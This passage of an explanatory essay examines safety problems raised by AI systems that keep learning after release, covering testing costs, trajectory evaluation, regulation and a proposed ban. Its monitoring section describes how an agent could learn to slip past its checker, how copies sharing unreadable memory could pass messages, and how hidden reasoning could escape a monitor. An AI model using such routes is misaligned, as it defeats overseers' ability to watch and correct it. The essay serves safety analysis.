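Limiting how far the weights can move has another difficulty. Earlier research cited by Bach and colleagues describes a "safety basin", a region around an aligned model's weights within which small random changes leave its refusals intact. Safety collapses abruptly at the edge, whereas the model's abilities decline gradually. An agent could therefore pass every safety test until shortly before it failed badly. A limit on distance would help only if it kept the weights well inside the basin, and the distance to the edge varies by direction.

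How much ability a developer would give up by tightly limiting weight updates depends on the work. Some researchers think readable notes will be enough to automate most office jobs. Byrnes thinks language models cannot do open-ended learning of the kind that took people from prehistory to modern science, but that if he is wrong, it would at least require continual weight updates. If both opinions are right, the developer would lose little ability in accounting but a great deal in mathematics or cancer research.

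### Monitoring an agent that learns

Developers can also have a second model check an agent's actions as it works. If the checker is a weaker model that the developer trusts, its weights and memories should probably stay fixed so that it remains trustworthy. But if the agent learns from the checker's decisions, it learns from every rejection what the checker notices, which in effect trains the agent to get past the checker.

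One way to prevent this is to delay each update until the checker has approved the action that would cause it, so that the agent learns nothing from rejected actions. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that this would reduce ability only a little. However, the method requires a learning process that the developer can interrupt, and an agent that directs its own learning might not allow that.

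If the checker is another copy of the agent and the two share memories that people cannot read, one could leave messages for the other. A checker without those memories would know less than the agent it is checking. Unreadable memory might also let an agent reason at length without writing any of it down, so a monitor of its written reasoning would see nothing wrong. If the memory is readable, the monitor has more evidence than it would have for a frozen model, because it can see what the agent chose to remember.

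### Testing a path instead of a version

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that testers should study how a learning system changes, not only the version at release. They write $z_{s,t}$ for the system's internal state, including its memories and weights, after turn $t$ of session $s$. The probability that the system gives output $y$ to input $x$ is $p(y \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. A frozen system with no memory is always in state $z_{0,0}$, so a test of that state applies to every user. Two copies of a learning system, however, may be in different states by the end of their first day.

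Testing every state is not feasible, so they propose two tools, a sandbox and a monitor. In the sandbox, many copies of a system go through long simulated periods of work. Testers can script the tasks, simulate users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose its own tasks. At intervals they pause learning and measure each copy's abilities and dispositions. The monitor learns from these records to forecast how a system will change, so that developers can intervene beforehand. Chen, Huang and colleagues' tests of whether an agent asks for missing details are a small example of the sandbox approach. The rate of asking rose and then fell, so a test at any one point would have missed the pattern.

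Forecasts may fail if small differences between states grow quickly, as they do in weather systems. If an initial error $\delta_0$ grows exponentially at a rate $k$, then after a time $t$ it is

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\, e^{kt}$$

Suppose a monitor measures an agent's candour to within 0.1 percentage points, and the error in a forecast based on that measurement doubles every week. After ten weeks the error is about 100 points and the forecast is worthless. Measuring ten times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by only a little over three weeks.

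A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, with only rare experiences leading to the bad ones. If 1,000 simulated careers all end well, and they resemble real use, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% would end badly. Among a million users, that allows for up to about 3,000 bad outcomes. An attacker could also look for the rare experiences that cause them.

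Pacchiardi and colleagues do not know how common these problems are. They report no experiments and recommend studying existing systems to find out, since many already learn through stored memory. They also suggest making systems easier to forecast, such as by choosing updates that bring different states closer together or by stopping an agent from learning beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable.

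### The number of models and the size of updates

Whether it is affordable to keep dispositions stable while models learn depends on three quantities that Chan identifies in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*: how many models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are. In one of her two scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which updates every minute as it learns about the business. In the other, half of all adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives.

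The company scenario produces 500 × 1,440 = 720,000 new versions a day. If a full set of safety tests took one hour on one processor, testing every version would require 30,000 processors running continuously. Testing each company's model once a day would take only 21 processors, but each model would go through 1,440 updates between tests.

Whether a daily test is enough depends on how much each update can change the model. If no single update can raise the rate of a given kind of misconduct by more than 0.001 percentage points, a day's 1,440 updates can raise it by at most 1.44 points, and the developer has time to respond. If each update can add 0.1 points, a model could in principle go from never misbehaving to always misbehaving between two tests. A developer with a limited testing budget therefore has a practical reason to limit the size of each update.

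Personal assistants would be harder to test because there would be roughly three billion of them. Testing each one just once a year would mean more than eight million tests a day. A developer could find common faults by testing a sample, but would learn little about any particular assistant.

Chan suggests some less demanding checks. Classifiers that read a model's internal activity can work about as well as language models that read its output, with a fraction of the compute. Testers can also check for consistency without knowing the right answer. A self-driving car should obey traffic law the same way by day and night, even if the law has changed since the car's release. An assistant should admit an error as readily to a cheerful user as to an angry one. This check would catch an assistant that flatters only some users but not one that flatters everybody.

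Chan thinks these checks are probably insufficient and says nobody has yet applied them to continual learning. Repeating tests also creates a problem, because a model that learns from everything it encounters may learn the tests. The developer would then need to keep test results out of the training signal and replace the tests regularly.

### Laws for a product that changes

Many rules for AI are also written for models that don't change after release. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that parts of the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. That amount is a rough measure of what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable if the model gains abilities in use. An audit before release may then be a poor guide to what the model can do after a year in a pharmaceutical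 laboratory.

Continued learning also makes it harder to decide who is responsible. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer who takes effective steps to stop a model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent then uses it in a way that unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but had little chance of understanding or preventing it, while the developer, who has the expertise, no longer controls what the model learns. Laws that regulate the developer's conduct instead of its models face a similar difficulty, because important changes may happen after the developer's work is done.

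Regulators could require continuous monitoring of each customer's version, but that would mean watching what people do with a system that knows a great deal about them. Wilf-Townsend also raises the possibility of regulating how developers allow their models to change, which seems more promising. A rule could require a tested limit on updates, a saved copy to return to and a record of what the system has learned, and the developer could comply with all three before release. But it would be hard to enforce on a model that runs on a user's own computer.

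### Doing without continual learning

In a February 2026 interview with the journalist Ross Douthat, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that a simpler way to make AI safe might be to do without continual learning, which he doubted was necessary. He said that fixed weights had made alignment easier, because an agent that meets a million different situations is still the same agent, and that learning on the job would bring new alignment problems. He thought an international agreement to avoid continual learning might be possible, though he remained sceptical.

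Such an agreement would first have to define what it forbids. ChatGPT and Claude already keep memories, and Cursor has released retrained weights within hours of collecting the data. A ban on weight updates during use would still allow Cursor's retraining cycle. Banning all learning from users would rule out products people already rely on. A minimum period of testing between versions might be easier to define, and it would also restore developers' last-mover advantage, at least for the weights.

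The commercial value of continual learning makes it hard for developers to limit it. A system that learns on the job can adapt to one company's business, keep up with a changing world and avoid solving the same problem again in every session. If one developer gives this up, its customers can go to another. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that open-source developers will release agents with unbounded updates once the methods are widespread, and a large gap in ability could then push companies that had preferred bounded updates to follow.

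The size of that gap is therefore crucial. If a model with frozen weights and readable notes can do most of the work that customers pay for, developers could give up unbounded learning and lose little, and an agreement to do so would have a reasonable chance of lasting. If Byrnes is right that the hardest research needs continual changes to the weights, developers would be under the most pressure to abandon restraint with the most capable systems, where a change in dispositions could do the most harm.
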